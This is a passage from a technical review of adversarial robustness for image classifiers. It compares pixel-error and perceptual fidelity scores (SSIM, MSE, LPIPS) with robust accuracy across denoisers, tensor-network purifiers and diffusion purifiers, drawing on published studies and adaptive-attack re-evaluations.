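Within a single attack, DSSIM was a fair guide to how often people noticed the perturbation. For NES, the share of correct judgements rose from 47% at a DSSIM of 0.013 to 82% at 0.062, with small reversals in between. DSSIM was less reliable for comparing attacks. Bandits and Square had the same DSSIM at the settings in the first two rows, yet people did little better than guess on one and got 71% right on the other. With 100 faces per setting, the sampling error is about five percentage points, so chance may explain part of this gap. Chance is less likely to explain the last two rows, where DSSIM ranks the attacks in the wrong order. The Square attack changes square blocks of the picture, and SSIM may understate how visible these changes are, as it did with the broad stains on the rendered floor.

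Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues found that average DSSIM rose almost in proportion to average L2 distance, and concluded that reporting both adds little. The relationship holds loosely at best across attacks, as the last two rows of the table show. L2 distance and DSSIM rank the four settings in the same order except for the top pair, Square and NES, where L2 distance matches the viewers' ranking.

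### Recognising the picture at equal pixel distance

A viewer may notice a change and still easily say what the picture shows. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested recognition with 399 people in three studies. One study used handwritten digits, and the other two used CIFAR-10 pictures, each of which people gave one of ten labels. One group saw unaltered pictures, and the other two groups saw attacked versions with the same pixel distance limit but different SSIM.

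In one study, every attacked picture lay at an L2 distance of 6 from its original, with pixel values on a 0-to-1 scale. The researchers started the attack from a version at that distance with either high or low SSIM. In the other study, they ran PGD with a budget of 0.1 and adjusted the picture after each step to raise or lower its SSIM.

| Pictures shown | Labelled correctly, L2 study | Labelled correctly, PGD study |
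|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 91% |
| Attacked, steered towards high SSIM | 89% | 79% |
| Attacked, steered towards low SSIM | 57% | 36% |

Sharif and colleagues present this as evidence against pixel distances, but it is also among the better evidence for SSIM. With the pixel limit held fixed, changes chosen to lower SSIM made people much worse at recognising the picture. Their confidence also fell, from 4.37 to 2.97 on a five-point scale in the L2 study. The result does not cleanly compare SSIM with MAE, because two pictures at the same L2 distance can have different L1 distances. The changes were also large. An L2 distance of 6 on these small pictures is a PSNR of about 19 dB, and a budget of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller limits might make it impossible to fool people.

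They also warn against using SSIM as the replacement. When they swapped two actors' faces in a photograph, the result scored 0.95 against the original, higher than a copy with added noise, which scored 0.87. A picture of a horse that had been slightly shifted and rotated scored only 0.36, although it still looked much like the original.

Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, make the more positive case for SSIM. They attacked a handwritten 3 from MNIST, a standard set of digit images, in two ways. The elastic net attack, which keeps a mixture of L1 and squared L2 distance small, produced an image at an L1 distance of 10.95 from the original. Their own attack started from that image and searched for an adversarial image with better SSIM, ending at an L1 distance of 10.88. Over 784 pixels, both distances give an MAE of 0.014, and the L2 and maximum distances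 were also nearly equal. SSIM, however, was 0.39 for the elastic net image and 0.58 for theirs. They describe the elastic net image as nearly destroyed beyond recognition and their own as easy for a person to read.

Here SSIM separates two images that no pixel distance can tell apart. The same happened more widely when Hameed and György sorted attacked digits by SSIM, and the lowest-scoring images from the elastic net attack were unrecognisable. They also searched directly for images with high SSIM scores. Such a search could easily have exploited flaws in the formula and produced ugly images with good scores, but they report that the images improved, which also counts in SSIM's favour.

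They report no viewer study, so they judged legibility themselves. MNIST images are also mostly black background, where SSIM heavily penalizes even faint changes, so a score of 0.39 may reflect how much of the background an attack changed as well as damage to the digit. The same SSIM threshold also meant different things on different datasets. On CIFAR-10, Hameed and György considered an SSIM of about 0.7 enough to keep the subject recognisable, but they could still see changes at 0.95 and above.

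On MNIST, more than 80% of their attack attempts produced an image that had an SSIM of at least 0.8 and that the classifier got wrong. A legible image with a high SSIM can therefore still contain a working attack, which matters when judging defended images.

### Purified images

Viewers in all these studies judged attacked images, not purified ones. TID2013 includes viewers' ratings of denoised photographs, but the noise was ordinary rather than adversarial. A purifier can blur fine texture, leave compression blocks or invent plausible detail, and thresholds for noticing FGSM patterns are little help in predicting how visible those errors are.

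Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2024) nonetheless used SSIM and PSNR to judge perceptual quality in *Guardians of Image Quality*, which compared 25 defences for neural networks that predict how good a picture looks. They required a purifier to restore the picture's perceptual quality as well as the network's prediction, and scored that quality by adding the picture's SSIM to its PSNR divided by 40. Viewers had rated the test photographs, but only before any attack or purification.

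Gushchin and colleagues chose the two scores for their simplicity and robustness, but note that the grade is unsuitable for defences that flip, crop or rotate the picture. The grade may have another problem. Its PSNR part alone would put Sen and colleagues' two just-noticeable versions of the macaw 0.31 apart, although viewers found them equally hard to tell from the original.

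## Denoisers with low pixel error and low accuracy

A good MAE or SSIM also doesn't guarantee that the classifier is safe, even though it should label a purified image correctly if that image is close to the clean one. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) found an early example of this in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. They trained two networks to remove adversarial perturbations, and the one with less than half the pixel error gave the classifier much less protection against attacks aimed at it. Both denoisers are now mainly of historical interest, but they show the problem more clearly than most later work because they share a training goal and differ in design.

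### Two denoisers trained on pixel error

The classifier was Inception V3, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Liao and colleagues took 30,000 of these photographs and attacked each in seven ways, using FGSM and its iterative version against Inception V3 and two other classifiers. They then trained each denoiser on the adversarial images to minimize the L1 distance ‖x − x̂‖₁ between the clean image x and the denoiser's output x̂, which amounts to minimizing MAE. They call this design a pixel-guided denoiser.

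One of the two denoisers was an autoencoder, which compresses the image through a narrow layer and rebuilds it from the compressed version. The other was a U-net, which has extra connections that carry fine detail past the narrow layer. The U-net predicts the perturbation and subtracts it from the input, so it doesn't have to rebuild the whole image.

Liao and colleagues tested the defence on attacked versions of 10,000 other photographs. Some attacks targeted Inception V3. Others targeted Inception V4, a related classifier not used in training, to test the defence against perturbations made for a different network. Perturbation budgets are given in pixel levels out of 255.

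| Images | Pixel error: no defence | Autoencoder | U-net | Accuracy: no defence | Autoencoder | U-net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0.0360 | 0.0150 | 76.7% | 58.3% | 75.3% |
| Aimed at V3, ε = 4 | 0.0177 | 0.0359 | 0.0140 | 14.5% | 51.4% | 20.0% |
| Aimed at V3, ε = 16 | 0.0437 | 0.0360 | 0.0164 | 14.4% | 36.7% | 13.8% |
| Aimed at V4, ε = 4 | 0.0176 | 0.0360 | 0.0140 | 61.2% | 55.9% | 67.5% |
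| Aimed at V4, ε = 16 | 0.0451 | 0.0369 | 0.0181 | 41.0% | 48.8% | 55.7% |

Only the ratios between these errors are safe to interpret, because the undefended error at ε = 4 is 0.0177, which is above the maximum possible on a scale from 0 to 1 (4/255, or 0.0157).

Against the stronger attack on V3, the U-net removed more than 60% of the pixel error, but accuracy was slightly lower than with no defence. The autoencoder left more than twice as much error as the U-net but gave nearly three times the accuracy. At ε = 4, the autoencoder doubled the error of the undefended image while raising accuracy from 14.5% to 51.4%.

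In the other three rows, which cover clean images and attacks made for V4, the U-net had both the lower pixel error and the higher accuracy. Pixel error was therefore a reasonable guide to how much a denoiser harms clean images and how well it handles attacks made for another network. It failed as a guide when the attack targeted the classifier in use.

Even without a denoiser, undefended images with almost the same pixel error can be classified with very different accuracy. At ε = 4, the attacks on V3 and V4 produced pixel errors of 0.0177 and 0.0176, but V3 correctly labelled 14.5% of the images from the attack on V3 and 61.2% of those from the attack on V4.

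The autoencoder's error is also nearly the same in every row, including the one with no attack. Most of it therefore comes from detail that the narrow layer loses from any picture, and little from leftover perturbation. MAE weights both kinds of error equally, although they affect the classifier very differently.

### How a small residue grows

To find out why the U-net did so badly, Liao and colleagues followed its remaining error through the classifier. They compared the activations that a defended image and its clean image produce at each layer l:

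$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1}{\|f_l(x)\|_1}$$

f_l(x) is the vector of activations at layer l, so E_l is the error at that layer as a share of the clean signal. E_l was averaged over 30 adversarial images with ε = 16. For comparison, it was also averaged over the adversarial images without a defence and over images with Gaussian noise.

At the classifier's input, the U-net's output had much less error than the adversarial image. The relative error then grew from layer to layer, and by the last layer it was close to that of the undefended attack and far above that of the random noise. Liao and colleagues call this error amplification. The classifier picks its label from the last layers, so the label depended on the amplified error.

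The U-net left only a small error, but that error still had the pattern the classifier was sensitive to. The classifier does not magnify every small error, since random noise went through the same layers and had a much smaller effect.

### Training on the classifier's outputs

Liao and colleagues then kept the U-net and changed only what it had to minimize. In place of pixel error, they used the difference between the classifier's responses to the defended and clean images:

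$$\text{loss} = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1$$

They call the result a high-level representation guided denoiser. In their default version, l is the layer of raw class scores, which the classifier then converts into probabilities. The classifier stays fixed during training.

On images attacked through V3 at ε = 16, accuracy rose to 69.2%, compared with 13.8% for the same network trained on pixels. At ε = 4 it was 75.2%, and on clean images it was 76.2%, half a point below the undefended classifier's accuracy.

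The guided denoiser's outputs, however, had more pixel error than the adversarial images it received. Judging by the 30 test images, the pixel-trained U-net had the lowest pixel error at ε = 16, followed by the autoencoder and then the guided denoiser. Their order by accuracy was the reverse, with the guided denoiser the most accurate and the pixel-trained U-net the least.

Liao and colleagues plotted the change each denoiser made to each pixel value against the adversarial perturbation at that pixel. Perfect removal would give a straight line with a slope of 1. The pixel-trained U-net's slope was below 1, so it removed only part of the perturbation. The guided denoiser's slope was above 1, with a wide scatter. They conclude that it removed some of the perturbation and also added changes of its own that pushed the classifier towards the right answer.

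These changes also helped a different kind of image classifier. When Liao and colleagues put the denoiser trained with Inception V3 in front of a ResNet, accuracy at ε = 16 rose from 38.4% to 71.7%. A purifier can therefore help a classifier by moving the picture further from the original, which worsens the picture's fidelity score.

### What happened under adaptive attack

Liao and colleagues called the attacks on V3 "white-box", which normally means the attacker knows the whole system. In a footnote, they accept that "oblivious" is the better word, since the attacks did not account for the denoiser.

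A version of the guided denoiser later placed first among 107 defences in a contest that Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. Its accuracy averaged 95.3% against the attacks that all the teams, including its own, had entered for use on unknown classifiers, but was 11.8% against the most damaging attack. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, ranked only 24th by average accuracy.

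Two groups then attacked the denoiser and the classifier together. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, used the code and trained networks that Liao and colleagues had released. The denoiser is a neural network, so an attacker can compute gradients through it. Athalye and Carlini ran ordinary PGD on the combined system with a budget of 4/255, and accuracy fell to 0%, compared with 75.2% under the oblivious attacks at the same budget. They could also make the system give every image a wrong label of their choosing.

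*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) reports the same result with half the perturbation budget. In its replication, with ε at 2 pixel levels, the guided denoiser reached 75% accuracy against perturbations computed for the classifier alone, and 0% when PGD attacked the denoiser and classifier together. The paper uses the term "obscurity" for such a gap, where adversarial images exist but the test attack fails to find them.

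They also re-tested PixelDefend, a purifier that uses a generative model to make each picture more probable. It can change each pixel value by at most 16 levels, so its output stays fairly close to its input. That limit gave no protection against an attack that took the purifier into account. On CIFAR-10 with ε at 8 levels, such an attack reduced accuracy to about 10%, compared with 75% against FGSM images made for the bare classifier.

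One argument for oblivious tests, from Liao and colleagues, is that attackers of real systems rarely have full access, which makes protection against attackers without it more desirable. Kurakin and colleagues accept that denoising can work in practice against an attacker who doesn't know the system, and cite the contest as proof. Athalye and Carlini reply that a serious attacker would at least consider that a defence might be in place. In their experience, defences that fail against attackers with full access tend to fail against those without it too.

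Neither low pixel error nor high accuracy under a weak attack is therefore evidence of robustness. The pixel-trained U-net had low error but failed even the oblivious test, while the guided denoiser had high error, passed that test and then failed the adaptive one. Both re-tests of Liao and colleagues' work dealt with the guided version, so they did not measure how the autoencoder performs under an adaptive attack. Its 51.4% is not a measure of robust accuracy either, because an attacker can use its gradients too.

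The weak test remained in use after the re-tests. In *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness*, Sivamani (2019) trained an autoencoder with a loss that combined pixel error and differences in a second network's internal features. It reached 38.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, but only against an attacker unaware of the defence. Sivamani argues that the second network makes an end-to-end attack very difficult. However, that network is used only to compute the training loss, so an attacker needs gradients only through the autoencoder and the classifier.

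### Removing most of a known perturbation

A real denoiser leaves some of the perturbation behind and also damages the picture, so the two effects are hard to separate. Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) separated them in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*. They assumed that the perturbation was known exactly, which is impossible for a real defence, then deleted a chosen share of it at random and left the clean picture untouched. They used a ResNet-152 classifier and 10,000 ImageNet photographs.

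With FGSM at ε = 8, deleting half the perturbation had almost no effect on accuracy. Deleting 80% raised accuracy from 11% to 17%, compared with 79% on clean images. The remaining 20% gives an MAE of about 1.6 levels out of 255, or 0.006 on the 0-to-1 scale. Few real purifiers would come that close to the original. Even with ε at 1, accuracy after 80% removal was nearly 30 points below the clean figure. Gaussian noise had no obvious effect on the classifier at any proportion tested.

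Without a defence, ResNet-152's accuracy was 16.4% under FGSM at ε = 1 and 10.9% at ε = 8. Making the perturbation eight times as large lowered accuracy by only 5.5 percentage points, so a purifier could remove most of the larger perturbation and still leave enough to mislead the classifier.

Niu and colleagues also tested whether the harm comes from a perturbation's fine detail, the assumption behind many filtering defences. They used a wavelet transform to split each perturbation into four bands, one for the coarse pattern and three for horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. They then deleted selected bands from PGD perturbations and measured accuracy again.

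| Part of the perturbation deleted | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 2 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse band | 2% | 3% | 6% | 18% |
| Horizontal or vertical detail (either one) | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Diagonal detail | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Everything except diagonal detail | 70% | 70% | 70% | 72% |

Deleting any one band helped little, because the attack could still succeed through the others. Deleting the coarse band helped most, but a purifier that only smooths away fine grain leaves that band in place. Similarly, Kurakin and colleagues observe that adversarial perturbations look like fine noise to people, but blurring them often reveals a substantial coarse component.

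The last row shows that accuracy can differ widely even when similar amounts of the perturbation remain. Keeping only diagonal detail would leave a quarter of the MSE if the perturbation's squared error were spread evenly over the four bands, while deleting 80% of the values at random leaves a fifth. Accuracy was 70% in the first case and 17% in the second. The comparison is rough because the even spread is an assumption and the two accuracy figures come from different attacks, but a gap of more than 50 points is large enough to tolerate considerable error.

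SSIM would not correct this problem. It is most sensitive to the finest patterns, so it would heavily penalize residual diagonal detail, the only kind in the table that did little harm to the classifier.

Measuring what remains of an attack inside a network doesn't fully solve the problem either. Niu and colleagues passed clean and attacked images through an autoencoder's encoder and removed part of the difference between their features. When they removed 75% of the difference, accuracy under PGD was only about 48%.

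Niu and colleagues' own purifier complicates the case against pixel training. It compresses coarse and fine features separately, and they trained it on L1 error, as Liao and colleagues trained the U-net. Under oblivious PGD at ε = 8, accuracy was 53.7% with the purifier and 0% without it. Together with the autoencoder's results, this suggests that a pixel-trained purifier can remove the harmful part of an attack if its design forces it to discard information. Niu and colleagues also report 58.7% accuracy at ε = 4 against an attacker with full access. That attacker aimed for randomly chosen labels, which is harder than causing any error, so the figure may overstate the purifier's robustness.

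### Why the direction of an error matters more than its size

In the linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain FGSM, two errors with the same MAE can have very different effects. The classifier's score is w·x, so a perturbation δ shifts it by w·δ.

The largest shift within the budget comes from the FGSM pattern, δ = ε sign(w):

$$w \cdot \delta = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon \|w\|_1$$

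With random signs instead, the average shift is zero. Its variance is the sum of the separate variances, ε²wᵢ², so the typical shift is

$$\epsilon \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^2} = \epsilon \|w\|_2$$

For weights drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average size of a weight is σ√(2/π). The first sum is then about nσ√(2/π) and the second about σ√n, which gives

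$$\frac{\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}$$

A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the ratio is about 310. Both perturbations have an MAE of exactly ε and equal MSE and PSNR. SSIM can't distinguish them either, because the signs of independent random weights also form a random pattern.

This explains why partial removal achieves so little. If a purifier shrinks the attacker's pattern to a fifth of its size, the remaining shift is about 62 times what random noise at the full budget would typically cause. To reduce the shift to the level of that noise, the purifier would have to remove 99.7% of the pattern.

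The linear model also roughly accounts for Niu and colleagues' figures. Deleting 80% of the values at random cuts the shift to a fifth, so what remains of an attack at ε = 8 should do about as much harm as a full attack at ε = 1.6. Their undefended accuracy under FGSM was 16.4% at ε = 1 and 11% at ε = 2, close to the 17% they found after deletion. When the remaining perturbations have the same pattern, the shift is proportional to MAE, so MAE ranks them correctly. The ranking fails when MAE is used to compare them with other kinds of damage, as with the U-net and the autoencoder.

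The model also shows why adaptive attacks succeed. If the purifier is a matrix P, the system's score is w·Px. An adaptive attacker then works with the weights Pᵀw and can shift the score by at most ε‖Pᵀw‖₁. Removing the old pattern, ε sign(w), helps against this attacker only to the extent that it makes that shift small.

Suppose a purifier deletes exactly the pattern sign(w) and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. It removes an FGSM perturbation completely. If the picture's values are typically around half the full range, the purifier changes each of them by only about a third of a level, so both MAE and SSIM are nearly perfect. With Gaussian weights, however, an attacker who knows about the purifier can still shift the score by about 60% as much as without it, and the MAE of the defended image then rises to almost ε. The example is artificial, since this purifier would also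 weaken the score's response to clean pictures, but it shows that a defense can have excellent fidelity under an oblivious attack and still protect poorly against an adaptive one.

### Where the linear picture stops

Deep networks behave almost linearly for small enough changes to their input. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) use the gradient of the loss at the given image in place of a linear model's weights. An attack with budget ε then raises the loss by approximately ε times the L1 norm of that gradient. They prove that, before training, this norm grows with the square root of the number of input values for many common network designs. In their experiments, the growth persisted after training but weakened as they penalized large gradients more heavily.

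Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier estimated that the attacker's shift grows in direct proportion to the number of pixel values, n, which assumes that the average weight stays the same size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that designers usually start networks with smaller weights when there are more inputs, so the shift grows with the square root of n instead. With a variance of 1/n per weight, random noise causes a typical shift of about ε whatever the size of the picture, and the aligned pattern causes a shift of about 0.8ε√n.

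The ratio of 310 depends on how evenly the sensitivity is spread. If all the weights had the same magnitude, the ratio would be √n, or 388. If only 1% of the values had weight, all of equal magnitude, it would be about 39, and with a single pixel it would be 1. The gradients of trained networks are neither Gaussian nor independent from pixel to pixel, so 310 illustrates the scale and is not an estimate for Inception or ResNet.

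A larger perturbation can also move the image to a region where the gradient points in a different direction. If the model were linear, no attack, including PGD, could do better than FGSM. Yet Niu and colleagues found that undefended accuracy at ε = 1 was 16.4% under FGSM and 0.5% under PGD. FGSM also became slightly less effective between ε = 4 and ε = 8, with accuracy rising from 9.6% to 10.9%. The linear formula therefore explains why the direction of a perturbation matters, but it can't predict accuracy at the budgets that papers commonly use.

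### A purifier that copies too well

Authors sometimes measure fidelity only on clean images, by comparing the purifier's output with its input. A purifier that returns its input unchanged gets a perfect score on this test, even though it removes no adversarial perturbation. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives results for a method that comes close to returning its input unchanged.

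Lin and colleagues' purifiers need no training data. Each one rearranges a picture's values into a larger array and approximates that array by a product of smaller ones. The approximation loses some detail and, ideally, the perturbation. They compared their own method with five existing ones on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, at ε = 8/255.

| Method | SSIM, clean image and its reconstruction | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | SSIM, reconstructions of clean and attacked image |
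|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor ring | 0.9938 | 94.3% | 1.0% | 0.9598 |
| Tensor train | 0.9526 | 87.3% | 36.1% | 0.9790 |
| PuTT | 0.9261 | 80.9% | 44.1% | 0.9770 |
| Quantized tensor ring | 0.9254 | 83.4% | 49.4% | 0.9853 |
| Quantized tensor train | 0.9253 | 84.6% | 51.6% | 0.9855 |
| Lin and colleagues' method | 0.9203 | 82.2% | 55.3% | 0.9863 |

SSIM on clean images ranks the six methods in exactly the reverse order of their robust accuracy. Three of the scores are within 0.001 of each other, so the perfect reversal is partly luck, but the highest and lowest scores are far apart. The tensor ring preserved clean images best and had the highest standard accuracy. It also preserved perturbations, and its robust accuracy was about 1%.

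Discarding more detail does not by itself fix low accuracy. Purifiers built on diffusion models add noise to an image and then remove it. *NADD* (2026), a recent example, warns that too much noise raises both reconstruction error and misclassification.

SSIM works much better in the last column, where Lin and colleagues purified the clean image and its attacked version separately and compared the two outputs. A high score means that the attack made little difference to what the classifier received. The scores rank the methods in order of robust accuracy, except that PuTT and the tensor train swap places. This comparison doesn't penalize a purifier for losing the same detail from both images, and that loss made up most of the error of Liao and colleagues' autoencoder.

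Lin and colleagues also report SSIM between the attacked image and its reconstruction. A lower score can be better here, because a reconstruction that closely copies the attacked image also keeps the perturbation. Their method had the lowest score of the six on this comparison, 0.8707, and the highest robust accuracy. Readers therefore can't interpret a purifier's SSIM score unless they know which two images it compares.

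## Four diffusion purifiers ranked by fidelity and by robustness

Lin and colleagues' purifiers rebuild a picture from its own values. Many other recent purifiers use a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture by gradually removing the noise. Such a purifier can invent detail to replace what it has destroyed, so its output may look natural yet differ from the original almost everywhere. In one test of four of these purifiers, those with better fidelity mostly had lower robust accuracy. Three other groups found that fidelity and accuracy improved together. Differences between the attacks explain much of the disagreement.

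### Adding noise and removing it

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, purifies in two stages. It first mixes the submitted image, x′, with fresh Gaussian noise, η:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x' + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\eta$$

The noise level t runs from 0 to 1,000, and ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as t rises. DiffPure adds noise only up to a chosen level, t*, well short of pure noise. A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier receives the result.

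At t* = 100, a common setting for CIFAR-10, the usual noise schedule makes ᾱ about 0.90. Relative to the picture, the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 levels out of 255, more than five times the common perturbation budget of 8. This noise hides the perturbation at any single pixel, but not across the whole picture. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, with weights of equal size, an FGSM pattern at that budget still shifts the score of a CIFAR-10 picture by about ten times as much as the noise typically does. The denoising stage therefore has to remove the pattern. The diffusion model was trained on ordinary pictures, so it is unlikely to reproduce a pattern that they rarely contain.

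A diffusion purifier must add enough noise to remove the attack without destroying the subject of the picture. Lei, Yam and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* for OSCP, their own purifier, which removes the noise in a single step. They tested it on 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 classifier, using PGD attacks with ε at 8/255 that were apparently computed for the classifier alone.

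| Noise level t* | 20 | 60 | 100 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 81.2% | 81.4% | 81.2% | 79.2% | 76.6% |
| Accuracy under attack | 43.4% | 56.0% | 59.4% | 66.4% | 68.4% |

Raising the noise level t* from 20 to 250 gained 25 points under attack and lost less than 5 points on clean images. Lei and colleagues do not give fidelity scores for each level, but fidelity should fall as t* rises because heavier noise destroys more of the original detail. The choice of noise level alone could therefore make less faithful purifiers look more robust.

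Two later methods change how noise is added or removed. GNSP, from Lee and Kim, purifies in eight rounds and uses less noise in the early ones. FreqPure, from Pei and colleagues, treats a picture as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. According to *MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which builds on FreqPure, each denoising step in FreqPure restores the strength of the submitted picture's coarse waves and keeps their positions close to the submitted ones. The diffusion model supplies the fine waves.

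FreqPure therefore keeps the broad layout of the picture, but it can also keep the coarse part of an attack. It relies on attacks barely changing the strength of coarse waves. But when Niu and colleagues deleted one band of a perturbation at a time, deleting the coarse band helped the classifier most.

### The test with four purifiers

CMAP uses a consistency model, which is related to diffusion models and turns noise into a picture in one step. It adjusts several noise inputs until the resulting pictures resemble the submitted image. The classifier then labels each picture, and the most common label becomes the final prediction.

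In *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced CMAP and compared it with the other three methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, a set of 64 × 64 pictures from 100 ImageNet categories. The attack was 200 steps of PGD, averaged over 20 random runs at each step, with ε at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet-100. They measured accuracy on 500 pictures and repeated each test three times. The fidelity scores compare the purified version of each attacked image with its clean original.

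| Pictures | Purifier | MSE | SSIM | LPIPS | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FreqPure | 0.0017 | 0.918 | 0.009 | 94.0% | 45.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | DiffPure | 0.0047 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 90.3% | 48.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | GNSP | 0.0076 | 0.716 | 0.049 | 90.4% | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CMAP | 0.0101 | 0.833 | 0.048 | 88.7% | 74.6% |
| ImageNet-100 | DiffPure | 0.0040 | 0.784 | 0.066 | 58.4% | 28.6% |
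| ImageNet-100 | FreqPure | 0.0056 | 0.589 | 0.153 | 56.4% | 30.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | CMAP | 0.0057 | 0.847 | 0.114 | 61.9% | 39.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | GNSP | 0.0068 | 0.644 | 0.113 | 59.9% | 33.4% |

On CIFAR-10, FreqPure scores best on all three fidelity measures but has the lowest robust accuracy. CMAP has the worst MSE and the highest robust accuracy.

A rank correlation puts a number on this. Rank the n methods from best to worst on fidelity and again on robust accuracy, and let d be the difference between a method's two ranks. Then

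$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means the two orders agree, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For SSIM on CIFAR-10, the differences in rank are 3, 1, 0 and 2, which gives −0.4. Zhang and colleagues do not report these correlations, so the values below are calculated from their results.

| Fidelity score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | −1.0 | −0.8 |
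| SSIM | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| LPIPS | −0.8 | −0.4 |

Five of the six values are negative, but four methods are too few to establish that fidelity generally harms robustness. Two unrelated orderings of four items would be exact opposites one time in 24. The values are also sensitive to small differences. FreqPure and CMAP have almost the same MSE on ImageNet-100, and swapping their ranks would change −0.8 to −0.4. The table does, however, contradict the assumption that the purifier with the best fidelity score protects the classifier best.

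Fidelity was a better guide to standard accuracy, where five of the six correlations are positive. On CIFAR-10 the correlation with MSE is 0.8, and the only two methods out of order are DiffPure and GNSP, whose standard accuracy is almost equal. This agrees with Liao and colleagues' result that pixel error was a reasonable guide to the harm a denoiser does to clean images. Zhang and colleagues also tried DiffBIR, a method designed to restore ordinary damaged photographs. Its standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.2%, higher than that of all four purifiers, but its robust accuracy was only 23.4%.

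CMAP has about twice DiffPure's MSE on CIFAR-10 but a higher SSIM. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CMAP smooths away natural noise in the original photographs, which would raise MSE. That may explain part of the higher MSE, but if pixel values run from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.0101 means a typical error of about 26 levels out of 255, which is a lot of natural noise. Gradual changes in brightness could also be responsible, because they raise MSE but hardly lower SSIM. CMAP's search also rewards high SSIM directly, so SSIM isn't a fair way to compare it with the other purifiers.

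Part of CMAP's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from choosing the label by a vote over ten pictures. When Zhang and colleagues used one of the ten at random instead, accuracy under PGD fell from 74.6% to 69.9%. A fidelity score for a single picture can't reflect that difference.

The ranking also changes with the attack. Doubling ε to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 kept the same order, with accuracy under PGD of 9.2% for FreqPure, 13.3% for DiffPure, 21.1% for GNSP and 64.5% for CMAP. But under PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5, FreqPure came first at 85.8% and DiffPure last at 82.0%. The maximum MSE under this L2 budget is about a twelfth of the maximum under a budget of 8/255. Preserving the picture may matter more when the perturbation is smaller, which would favour FreqPure.

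### What an unpurified image would score

Zhang and colleagues' fidelity results leave out the baseline of a purifier that returns every image unchanged. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 8/255, its output satisfies

$$\mathrm{MSE} \le \left(\frac{8}{255}\right)^2 \approx 0.00098$$

Every purifier in the CIFAR-10 results has a higher MSE than this limit, including FreqPure at 0.0017. The ImageNet-100 budget is 4/255, which gives a limit of 0.00025, and the best purifier's MSE is 16 times as high. By MSE, all four purifiers moved the image further from the original than the attack could have.

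Zhang and colleagues do not state their pixel scale, which affects part of this conclusion. Diffusion models usually work with values from −1 to 1, and on that scale every limit is four times as high. The CIFAR-10 limit would then be 0.0039, and only FreqPure would fall below it. The ImageNet-100 limit would be 0.00098, still well below every purifier.

Lei and colleagues measured this baseline on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ε at 8/255. The attacked images had a PSNR of 34.2 dB against the clean ones. Images purified with either OSCP or DiffPure had 24.1 dB, which means about ten times the MSE. The attacked images also had better SSIM and LPIPS scores than the purified ones, although accuracy on attacked ImageNet images was close to zero without a defence. They present OSCP's small lead over DiffPure as evidence of greater fidelity, and it is, but it doesn't show that either purifier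 brought the images closer to the originals.

Purified images sometimes have a better SSIM than attacked images. In CIFAR-10 tests by Huang and colleagues, who developed MANI-Pure, this was true for three of four purifiers, and all four had a better LPIPS. The next table shows their results for a CLIP ViT-L/14 classifier beside those of Lei and colleagues.

| Image compared with the clean one | SSIM, ImageNet (Lei and colleagues) | LPIPS, ImageNet | SSIM, CIFAR-10 (Huang and colleagues) | LPIPS, CIFAR-10 |
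|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, no purifier | 0.891 | 0.155 | 0.820 | 0.440 |
| Purified by DiffPure | 0.716 | 0.262 | 0.834 | 0.211 |
| Purified by the group's own method | 0.734 | 0.237 | 0.927 | 0.113 |

The tests used different pictures, and Lei and colleagues ran DiffPure with much more noise (t* = 250 rather than 100). These differences could explain why the baseline does better than DiffPure in one test and worse in the other.

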